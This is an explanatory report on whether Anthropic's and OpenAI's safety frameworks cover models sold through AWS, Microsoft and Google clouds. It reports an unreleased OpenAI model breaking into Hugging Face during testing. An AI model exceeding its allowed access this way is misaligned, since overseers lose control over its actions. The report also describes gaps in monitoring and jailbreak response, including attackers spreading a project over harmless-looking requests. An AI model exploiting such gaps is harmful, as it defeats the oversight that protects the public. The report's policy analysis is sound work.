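# Whether frontier developers' safety commitments cover models served through third-party clouds

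## How a frontier model reaches customers through another company's cloud

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (the GPT models) and Google (Gemini). They publish promises about the level of danger at which they will add protections, the filters they run on a released model, and what customers may not do with it. Many business customers buy instead from a cloud host, a company that sells access to another company's model on its own computing service. The large hosts are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. The question is whether a developer's promises still hold for a model that customers reach this way.

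A company that wants to use Claude Fable 5.2, for example, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can open an account with Anthropic and connect its software to Anthropic's own interface. It can also call the model through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from many developers. AWS's guide for startups, *Build AI agents that scale*, lists the same basic charge per token (a word or piece of a word) for both. The two routes differ in who runs the model and who can see what customers do with it.

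### The same model, bought two ways

When a customer buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic does nearly everything. It trained the model and keeps the model weights, the numbers that make up the model and let anyone who holds them run it. It operates the service, signs the customer to its own terms, handles the prompts and answers, and can close the account. It may well rent the machines the service runs on, but it decides what happens on them.

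On Bedrock, AWS takes over most of those jobs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, a documentation page comparing the ways to buy Claude through Amazon, lists AWS as the operator of the service, the party that sets usage limits and the only processor of the data. AWS keeps a separate deployment account for each developer's models, and the developer cannot access it, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore cannot access the account that runs Claude for Bedrock customers.

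The rules on who sees customers' traffic have changed twice in 2026. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that prompts and answers stayed inside AWS for every Claude model before Fable 5. When Fable 5 arrived in June, AWS told customers that they had to agree to share their data with Anthropic before they could use the model. That requirement no longer applies. Under the current rules in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, AWS staff may review it, and none of it goes to Anthropic. However, Anthropic makes this review a condition of access to the model, and AWS consults Anthropic before exempting a customer from storage.

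Access to a model can be cut off for one customer or for all of them. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS reserves the right to suspend customers who break the applicable terms or do not answer its questions. Anthropic has no access to the deployment account, so it presumably needs AWS to remove a model from Bedrock for everyone. Fable 5 became unavailable on Bedrock in June 2026, and AWS later announced its return in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

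### Who runs the service

Amazon also sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, a similarly named but quite different product that opened in May 2026. It is Anthropic's own service. Anthropic runs the model, and the data may leave AWS, while AWS checks the customer's identity and sends the bill. A customer who completes the set-up gets an Anthropic account and accepts Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. According to the AWS guide to the product, the AWS Service Terms apply too, so the customer has obligations to both companies. AWS documentation describes the product as a third-party offering and excludes it from AWS's compliance certifications.

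For the purposes of safety commitments, using Claude Platform on AWS is close to buying directly from Anthropic, whereas using Bedrock is not. In its documentation, Anthropic directs organisations to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the sole processor, or if they need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5, which are US government security standards for sensitive data. Some of the most sensitive government work therefore goes through Bedrock, where Anthropic has the least visibility.

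Who runs a model sold through Microsoft's Foundry service depends on who developed it. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models itself. Its privacy documentation states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI and that the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft filters the traffic, looks for patterns of abuse, and has its employees review what the system flags. According to a Microsoft customer FAQ, the models are the same ones OpenAI runs.

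Claude in Foundry reverses this arrangement. Customers can choose a version "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft's cloud, or one "Hosted on Anthropic". Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes both as services that Anthropic operates, and the choice only determines whose infrastructure they run on. With the Azure version, stored prompts stay on Azure, but Anthropic reviews flagged ones. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported that Anthropic also remains the seller. Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and its restricted sister model Mythos, are available only in the version that runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

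Google Cloud offers Claude in two versions, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". In the Google-managed version, which is part of Agent Platform, Google operates the model, sets the usage limits and governs how data is handled. Google also decides when to retire old models. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* says those dates can differ from Anthropic's own schedule, whereas Claude models in Foundry follow Anthropic's schedule. The Anthropic-managed version resembles Claude Platform on AWS, with Google handling access and billing, although the model runs on Google's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*.

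### Which models are on which clouds

Anthropic offers its models on the widest range of clouds. *Covered Models*, its list of Claude models capable enough to need extra rules on data retention and access, shows Fable 5.2 on all three large clouds. Mythos 5.2 is available only to partners Anthropic has approved.

OpenAI's models came to Amazon more recently. Amazon (2026) says it announced them in April 2026, then added GPT-5.5 in June and GPT-5.6 in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and it reached other companies' clouds within days. Microsoft began offering it to a limited group in Foundry on September 3, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) dates its general availability there to September 8. In May 2026, Google Cloud's *OpenAI models* listed only the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI has published.

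Google sells Gemini 4 on its own Agent Platform, where the Argon version became generally available in October (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, 2026). Because Google is both the developer and the host, its safety commitments don't have to carry over to another company.

| Model and cloud service | Who runs the service | Where the model runs | A leading model on offer |
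|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic manages | Fable 5.2 |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Azure or Anthropic's infrastructure; Fable only on the latter | Fable 5.2 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google Cloud | Fable 5.2 |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Fable 5.2 |
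| GPT on Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | GPT-6 Astra |
| GPT in Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Azure | GPT-6 Astra |

The hard cases are those in which the cloud host runs the service. When Anthropic runs the service, it can apply its own safeguards regardless of which company bills the customer. On Bedrock, on Google-managed Claude and for GPT models in Foundry, the developer relies on the host to carry out at least part of the developer's safety commitments.

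### What developers promise, and what binds them

The broadest of these promises is the safety framework, a published policy that ties the training and release of models to assessed risk. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks typically set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Hosts that train models have frameworks too, but these may not cover other developers' models. Amazon's applies to "frontier models developed by Amazon", which do not include Claude, the Anthropic model offered on Bedrock.

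Deployment safeguards are measures that limit misuse of a released model. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that detects harmful requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Another safeguard is storing traffic for later review. Anthropic's reason is that some misuse shows up only across many requests, so a filter that examines one request at a time will miss it.

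A usage policy is addressed to the customer and sets out what people may not do with the model. Enforcing it requires someone to notice a breach and act on it.

How firmly a safety rule binds a company depends on its legal form. A framework that a developer publishes voluntarily is a promise. The developer can rewrite it, and outsiders who think the developer has broken it usually have no legal claim of their own. A contract binds its parties, who can enforce it against each other. A law applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a public authority can penalise a breach.

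Anthropic's usage policy is a web page that becomes part of a customer's contract with Anthropic once the customer completes the set-up for Claude Platform on AWS. A sale through Bedrock involves at least two relationships, one between the customer and AWS and one between AWS and Anthropic. Neither relationship gives legal force to Anthropic's public promises unless they are written into its contract.

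### Four tests of coverage

Whether a commitment "covers" a model on a cloud is really several questions, and people who disagree about it are often answering different ones. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Text: does the wording of the commitment include models that customers reach through a cloud host?
2. Contract: does an agreement oblige the developer, the host or the customer to do what the commitment describes?
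3. Operation: does the safeguard actually run on that cloud, whoever runs it?
4. Withdrawal: can the developer end access to the model there after release?

Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. A framework can mention cloud partners without obliging them to do anything. A host can run a good filter that no public document requires, and later remove it. Advice is weaker still. Anthropic recommends that customers of Google-managed Claude keep at least 30 days of logs so they can investigate possible misuse, but they are free to keep none.

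On the face of the documentation, the usage policy passes the contract test for Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, because AWS may check traffic for breaches of the developer's policy as well as its own and may suspend customers who do not comply with the applicable terms. But review of stored traffic fails the operation test. AWS does not retain Opus 4.8 prompts and answers, whatever setting the customer chooses. Automated checks can still catch a bad request as it arrives, but neither company can search a month of records to find a customer who spread a prohibited project over hundreds of harmless-looking questions. For Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, AWS keeps the records needed for such a search by default.

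## What Anthropic's scaling policy has said about partner clouds

For well over a year from October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a clause on partner clouds. It required Anthropic to document how its most tightly protected models would meet its safety criteria on another company's service. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026, has no such clause. Anthropic is free to rewrite a voluntary policy, so removing the clause did not in itself break a promise. But the removal raises doubts about whether the policy still covers models offered through another company's cloud, and about how much protection the old clause gave.

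### A promise about contracts

The earliest policy went further than the clause. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) committed to making its "distribution partners" follow its safety protocols whenever they used or licensed its models. Its contracts with them had to include a mechanism binding them to "the same or similar safety measures as Anthropic" against catastrophic risks. This applied at every safety level.

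A public promise that private contracts will contain a certain term links the text test to the contract test. Outsiders could not read the contracts, and the word "similar" leaves room for argument. Still, a host that signed such a contract would have had a definite obligation to Anthropic.

In version 1.0, Anthropic also reported that its partners already ran a classifier, a model that sorts text, to spot harmful prompts and answers. For more dangerous future models, it wanted prompts and answers kept for at least 30 days, but it allowed the customer to keep them, for instance in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic therefore accepted from the start that it might not be able to see these records.

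Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the contract requirement and instead required the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, to review major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, but the loss of the contract requirement is not among them. The changelog does explain that the safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive and more focused on outcomes, which is consistent with the change to the partner provisions.

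### The third-party environments clause

Version 2.0 also introduced the clause on partner clouds, as part of the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. The levels are loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required every model to meet the ASL-2 baseline. It required ASL-3 protections once a model crossed certain capability thresholds, or once Anthropic could no longer show that the model was safely below them. The most important threshold was the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

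ASL-3 had two halves. The Security Standard dealt with theft of the model weights. The Deployment Standard dealt with misuse by people who had access to the model, and to meet it Anthropic had to satisfy seven criteria. Six of them applied wherever the model ran:

- Threat modelling: map the ways an adversary could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe.
- Defence in depth: build several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses.
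- Red-teaming: have testers play the attacker, and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently.
- Rapid remediation: find and fix jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that get round the protections, before they add meaningfully to the danger.
- Monitoring: decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is acceptable, and check it regularly.
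- Trusted users: set rules for giving vetted customers a less restricted model, and control those customers by other means.

The seventh criterion, headed "Third-party environments", required Anthropic to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above" even where a partner's environment had different safeguards. The Security Standard ended with the same sentence. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the clause unchanged from version 2.0. Version 2.2 also kept it and changed only which insiders the Security Standard had to guard against.

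Some of the six criteria transfer easily to a partner's cloud. A map of threats is much the same whichever company sells access to the model. Red-teaming results transfer only if the host runs the same filters that the testers attacked. Remediation and monitoring are harder to transfer, because both may depend on stored records and because a fix made at Anthropic has to reach the host's copy of the model. Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) still includes the non-binding plans published alongside version 2.0, which list "cross-platform consistency" among the problems that needed more research.

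The documentation had to explain how the models would meet the criteria, so a note admitting that monitoring did not work on Bedrock would not have met the requirement. Anthropic made its case for each standard in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the report was good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they shared it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy. Anthropic had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, and it had committed to restrict deployment of the model if it could not make the case.

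The clause bound only Anthropic, however. It did not require any term in the host's contract, and it allowed for the host's safeguards to differ from Anthropic's. Anthropic had to publish summaries of its Safeguards Reports, but the summaries did not have to cover partner clouds. An outside reviewer was to check roughly once a year whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, but not whether the safeguards worked. The clause did not cover models at the ASL-2 baseline. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to bind its partners for every model, but by late 2024 it was promising to explain its partners' arrangements only for the most dangerous ones.

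### What Anthropic documented for Claude Opus 4

The clause first took effect with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the stronger protections, but could not rule it out. From the day of release, customers could reach the model through two partner clouds, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, as well as through Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Model report for Claude 4*.

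Its public account is a few lines in two tables of Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). For the Deployment Standard, the entry on third-party environments makes four points:

- The real-time classifier guards, which read prompts and answers as they pass and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons, were consistent across environments.
- The access controls, which decide which vetted customers are exempt from those guards, were uniform.
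- The bug bounty (rewards for people who report jailbreaks) and the monitoring of forums and black markets did not depend on where the model ran.
- Offline monitoring and the rapid response to jailbreaks operated in all environments, "with some technical implementation differences".

If Anthropic's own statement was accurate, the most important filter passed the operation test on both clouds in May 2025. The statement includes no test results.

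The last of the four points deals only briefly with the hardest part of the problem, offline monitoring, in which slower, more powerful classifiers search past traffic for jailbreaks that the live filter missed. Anthropic described this monitoring as subject to retention and privacy constraints. On Bedrock at that time, prompts and answers stayed inside AWS, so either AWS did the monitoring or Anthropic's software did it inside an account that Anthropic could not enter. Anthropic did not say which, or how long anyone kept the traffic. The "differences" could be trivial, or they could determine whether anyone was able to detect a patient attacker.

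The wording on security was firmer. Partners "must implement equivalent security controls", and Anthropic listed nine, including multi-factor authentication, code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration testing and protection against insiders. "Must" suggests that the partners had agreed to this, presumably in their contracts, but the table cites no contract. This requirement is the closest Anthropic came in 2025 to its 2023 promise to bind partners.

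Anthropic says it has a fuller account but has not published it. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of the internal report that the policy required. The appendix lists the evidence for each criterion, but the entry for third-party environments reads "documented internally but not shared externally for confidentiality reasons". Anthropic also withheld the details of its threat models, but it published a summary of them. Outsiders can't judge whether the internal document on partner clouds is convincing.

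Other passages of the Safeguards Report are indirectly relevant to clouds. Anthropic said it tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across "product surfaces" and would keep an inventory of the surfaces where its models are deployed, to check that it could still provide classifier guards, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response on them. The report does not define "product surfaces", but the model report for Claude 4 lists Bedrock and Vertex AI under "Access Surfaces", so partner clouds probably count. Before an existing model went onto a new surface, the Responsible Scaling Officer had to consider whether the safety case still held. If a change could materially weaken the case, the officer had 30 days to investigate and correct it. These procedures are sensible for a new cloud, but the public version of the report contains no results broken down by surface.

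That gap matters because the safety case depends on responding quickly. Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak that worked across the whole field of concern would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It based this estimate partly on its response time: 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier, one to two hours to evaluate it, and then sometimes days to deploy it. If a cloud host took an extra week to install the new classifier, attackers using that host would have the jailbreak for a week longer, and the estimate would be too optimistic for that host. Anthropic published a single estimate for the whole system, without separate figures for each cloud.

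### What version 3 says instead

Anthropic replaced the policy on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. According to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the older policy had promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models at acceptable levels whatever other companies did. Anthropic now argues that the overall danger depends on all developers, and that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

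The new policy has four main parts. A table lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's plans and its recommendations for the industry. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of Anthropic's models and the protections in place. The fourth part sets governance rules.

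None of these parts mentions third-party environments. Only more general wording covers hosted models, and the broadest is in the rules for Risk Reports. Each report must cover "all publicly deployed models", documenting the safeguards Anthropic has in place for each model and discussing how effective they are. A Claude model that any business can buy on Bedrock is publicly deployed on an ordinary reading, but Anthropic does not have to describe each cloud separately.

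The table of thresholds also carries over the ASL-3 protections. Where a model could help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" those protections, with a link to its announcement of them in May 2025. Anthropic had described them at the time as running in all environments, so the promise arguably brings that description with it. The argument has limits:

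- The protections that version 3.4 names include classifier guards, access controls, red-teaming and bug bounties. They include neither offline monitoring nor the rapid response to jailbreaks, the two measures whose implementation differed between environments, although the list is not meant to be complete.
- Anthropic reserves the right to change the specifics as long as the measures stay at least as robust.
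- A footnote says that this column of the table is an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and not a source of additional ones.

The Responsible Scaling Officer still reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. Versions 2.0 to 2.2 defined these as "i.e., deployment partnerships". Version 3.4 uses "e.g." instead, so partnerships are now one example of a major contract and the duty is, if anything, slightly wider. But the standard for the review is vaguer. Under version 2.2, the officer could check whether a draft agreement with AWS would let Anthropic meet the ASL-3 criteria on Bedrock. Now the officer has to compare the agreement with a policy that has no requirement specific to hosts. The officer also approves deployment decisions, so an objection could have influence inside the company. Anthropic does not commit to publishing the findings of these reviews, and the reviews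 give outsiders no right to see the contracts.

One goal from the Roadmap may matter more for clouds than the policy's wording. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Two months later AWS was telling customers that they had to share their data with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Anthropic has not linked the two in its policy updates, but the timing suggests that it was dealing with the weakness in offline monitoring through product rules, while the policy itself did not address it.

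### Why the clause went

The changelog gives no reason for removing the clause. Its entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long and leaves the summary of changes to a separate announcement. The entries for versions 3.1 to 3.4 describe specific amendments, none about partner clouds, so Anthropic almost certainly removed the clause in the February rewrite. Anthropic's list of versions offers marked-up comparisons for 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, so readers have to compare the old and new texts themselves to find the deletion. Version 2.2 had committed Anthropic to record "any differences" between versions in the changelog, but the entry for 3.0 gives little detail about a complete rewrite.

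In an appendix to version 3.4, Anthropic writes that specific lists of required controls had proved "overly rigid" as a way to plan for future capabilities, and that it now prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. The partner clause was on such a list and may have been dropped along with it, without anyone making a decision about clouds.

Yet most of the other items on the list returned in some form. Risk Reports must now include threat models. Red-teaming and access for trusted users are among the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic promises to maintain, and the recommendations for the industry include quick detection of misuse. Nothing has replaced the partner clause, though Anthropic could have restored it in any of the four amendments it made to the policy between April and July 2026, one of which came after readers had pointed out unclear wording.

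### Two readings of the silence

On the generous reading, the policy's silence about partner clouds means that it covers every channel. It refers to publicly deployed models without exception, and exempting models on Bedrock would require explicit wording. The policy's purpose also supports this reading. For weapons that need only basic training, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe through "product surfaces". Anthropic expects to meet that recommendation continuously, though it offers no guarantee. It could hardly do so while ignoring a major cloud, since an attacker would buy access wherever the filters were weakest.

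On the sceptical reading, Anthropic dropped a specific duty and put nothing in its place. Version 2.2 required it to address in writing the possibility that a partner's safeguards might differ, and to restrict deployment if it couldn't show that the criteria would be met. Under version 3.4, it could arguably comply by publishing a Risk Report that describes its classifiers in general terms and never mentions Bedrock. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a report's assessment is adequate. The officer, an Anthropic employee, also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means, and so would settle any dispute over whether it covers partner clouds.

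Hosted models are still within the policy, as the generous reading holds, so they pass the text test in a general way. But the sceptical reading is right that Anthropic no longer has a stated duty to show how its protections work on a host's service. Outsiders lost less than the deletion suggests, since they never saw the document that the old clause produced. The loss was probably greater for Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could count on a written case for partner clouds before an ASL-3 model went ahead. The new text does not guarantee them one.

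A Risk Report could restore much of this. Once Anthropic describes a safeguard in one, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes. If it stated plainly there that the same classifiers run on Bedrock and on Google's cloud, that would become a commitment. But Anthropic may redact passages to honour contracts with third parties, which could easily include its agreements with hosts. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each such redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Outside reviewers would see more than the public, but Anthropic must bring them in only when a heavily redacted report covers models that can automate AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

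## What the frameworks of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others say

OpenAI's safety framework applies to deployments, a term OpenAI does not define, and it names no cloud, reseller or host. It has no clause like the one on partner clouds that Anthropic dropped. Amazon sells OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but its own framework covers only models that Amazon develops. Of the two frameworks, therefore, only OpenAI's covers GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, and only through general wording.

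### A promise that developers and hosts both made

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The large hosts thus made the same commitments as the developers whose models they sell. The companies agreed to assess "their frontier models or systems" before deploying them, set thresholds for severe risk, and publish how they would stay below those thresholds. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below the thresholds. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

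The commitments do not specify who is deploying a model when one company runs another's. The word "systems" favours a broad reading, since Bedrock running Claude is a system that AWS operates, but "their" favours a narrower one in which each company is responsible for what it built. A footnote allows companies to consider the deployment context when setting thresholds, so a company could treat a partner's cloud as a separate case, but it is not required to.

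In a progress report on its summit commitments, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework as its guide to safe deployment. That document therefore largely determines what the Seoul commitment means for a GPT model served through a third-party cloud.

### What OpenAI counts as a deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026, but the posts on its *Safety* page from early October to November 9 included no new version.

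The framework tracks three areas of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High would make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and a model at Critical would create a new one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at Critical also needs such safeguards during development.

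These rules apply to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report, an internal document like Anthropic's of the same name, already deals with the risk. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include every frontier model it plans to deploy externally and significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing the weights. The examples don't mention launches on another company's cloud, but selling a model to AWS customers is an external deployment in any ordinary sense.

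The framework's wording suggests that OpenAI did not have hosts in mind. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders who review deployments, must consider the risk already present from "non-OpenAI deployments", which in context means rival developers' models. The framework describes OpenAI deploying its own models and rivals deploying theirs, but not a case like Microsoft running an OpenAI model in Foundry. Microsoft had been selling OpenAI's models on Azure for more than two years when this version came out, so the omission can't be explained by the arrangement being new.

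### Whether a new cloud calls for a new review

On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its frontier models were coming to Google Cloud. Microsoft's exclusive licence had ended earlier in the year, and the deal put OpenAI's models on all three large US clouds, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026). The deal can be used to examine what the framework requires when a model is offered on another company's cloud.

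Measurements of a model's dangerous abilities should still apply when the model is served through a third-party cloud. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and gives it the best tools available, to find the most an attacker could get out of the model. These tests measure the model itself, so the results don't depend on which company's machines run it.

The Safeguards Report carries over less easily. It must identify how severe harm could come about "for the given deployment" and match each route to protections. OpenAI expects to reuse most safeguards from one deployment to the next, which is reasonable if the evidence for them still applies. But some of the evidence it suggests collecting is about a particular service:

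- how quickly human reviewers act on an alert
- how long it takes to patch a newly discovered jailbreak
- how many accounts a tester can open before anyone notices.

OpenAI would presumably take these measurements on its own service. If Google's staff and software do the equivalent work on Google Cloud, the measurements are weak evidence of how well they do it. The framework calls for a new review when a significant change leaves the existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". Moving a model to a host that does its own monitoring is arguably such a change, but moving it to one that passes alerts to OpenAI might not be.

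OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides cases where coverage is unclear. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it, but a board committee oversees the process and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI promises to publish its findings for "major deployments", including the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold. It may summarise or redact those findings, and it does not promise separate ones for each host, so outsiders may never learn how the group ruled on a particular cloud.

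### Which safeguards go with the model

It is natural to assume that a decision not to release a model holds everywhere, while a safeguard built into the developer's own service stays behind when the model goes to a host. The second half of that assumption is only partly right. OpenAI's framework accepts several arguments that malicious users will not cause severe harm, and they depend on the host to different degrees:

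- **Robustness.** Users cannot get the dangerous help, for instance because OpenAI has trained the model to refuse or has removed the relevant knowledge. This protection is in the weights and goes wherever they go.
- **Usage monitoring.** Classifiers flag suspicious requests, people investigate, and the company bans offenders. Whoever operates the service has to do this or send the data to someone who will. OpenAI does not receive prompts from the GPT models in Foundry, so it cannot do this work there itself.
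- **Trust-based access.** Only people who are unlikely to misuse the model can reach it. A host can check identities, perhaps better than the developer can, because it already bills the customer. But someone whom OpenAI has banned could apply again through a host, and the framework makes no provision for sharing bans.

OpenAI needs only "one or more" of these arguments for each route to harm. It could in principle rely on refusals alone for a model on a partner's cloud, monitor only its own service, and still comply with the framework if it judged the remaining risk low enough. That would be weaker protection, because monitoring is meant to catch requests that get past refusals.

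Filters can also be moved to a third-party cloud if someone installs them there, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers in 2025. Monitoring and patching are harder to move, for the same reasons as with Claude. OpenAI calls its list of safeguards illustrative, so its framework does not guarantee any particular safeguard, even on OpenAI's own service.

### GPT-6 Astra and the framework under revision

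On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Its published list of measures covers its own systems, outside testers and government agencies, but does not mention cloud hosts.

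Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to an incident in which another unreleased model, during testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do, which shows that a developer can leave gaps in its safeguards even on machines it controls completely.

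The monitoring that OpenAI then made mandatory for its most capable training runs suggests what a host might have to do. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators follow up what they flag. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), staff halt the process if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI said the system requires roughly 20 per cent more computing on the workloads it monitors. OpenAI designed it for its own research, and these announcements do not extend it to customers' traffic on Bedrock or Foundry. To use something similar there, the host would have to run the classifiers alongside the model, supply the extra computing power, and have people available to stop a customer's job at short notice.

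On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model and announced stronger safeguards for it. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any model became this capable. It had also promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its statements around the release show that it was deciding what those safeguards should be, so the launch did not necessarily break the promise. But OpenAI's most dangerous release to date reached two other companies' clouds within about a week of its designation, while OpenAI was revising the framework, which still had no rule for hosts.

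### OpenAI's second framework

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, covers models that the company "has deployed externally" and, for some risks, models it uses only internally. Its definition of serious harm is much broader and can include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in losses. The framework does not define deployment or name any host either.

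OpenAI's wording is nonetheless more useful for deciding whether models served through clouds are covered. OpenAI commits to choosing protections "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Selling through AWS and Microsoft is plainly part of a distribution strategy, so a risk assessment that ignored those channels would be hard to reconcile with the text. OpenAI also lists "on- or off-platform activity" among the ways it may detect a safety incident. This allows for evidence from outside its own platform but does not oblige a cloud host to supply any.

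Other passages refer only to OpenAI's own systems and companies. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think its risk assessment no longer holds. One example is a change in the model's integration "into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. OpenAI does not mention integration into Microsoft's or Amazon's systems, which could undermine the assessment just as much, though the general rule would cover it. The document assigns responsibility for compliance to two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, and none to a host. OpenAI remains answerable for the model under its own framework, even where another company does the monitoring.

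### When the host already has the model

A developer's decision not to release a model applies to every channel only if hosts cannot start serving the model without the developer's approval. Microsoft's early access to GPT-4 shows how a host can act without that approval.

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In an October 2023 statement of its AI safety policies, Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Staff from both companies prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and managed the risks, including results from adversarial testing. Microsoft named GPT-4 as one of the models reviewed this way. On paper, this process addressed the cloud problem better than any current framework does, because the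 developer and the host examined the same evidence and a later deployment could trigger its own review.

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing with an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It then acknowledged small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and said the board had not reviewed them beforehand but had approved them later.

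Microsoft's admission makes it fairly certain that people outside the two companies used an early GPT-4 before the joint board had reviewed it. The test was apparently small, and it happened before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework, so it did not breach it. But it shows that a rule about release can fail when a host already has a working copy of the model. To prevent that, a developer needs control over the copy, or at least a contract that forbids early use and a way to detect it.

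It is unclear whether the joint board with Microsoft still meets. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks mentions it. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and OpenAI's own board can overrule the decision. Microsoft has no role in this process. Even if the joint board still meets, it would do less than it once did, because OpenAI now also sells through Amazon and Google, and a committee shared with Microsoft would have no obvious authority over either company.

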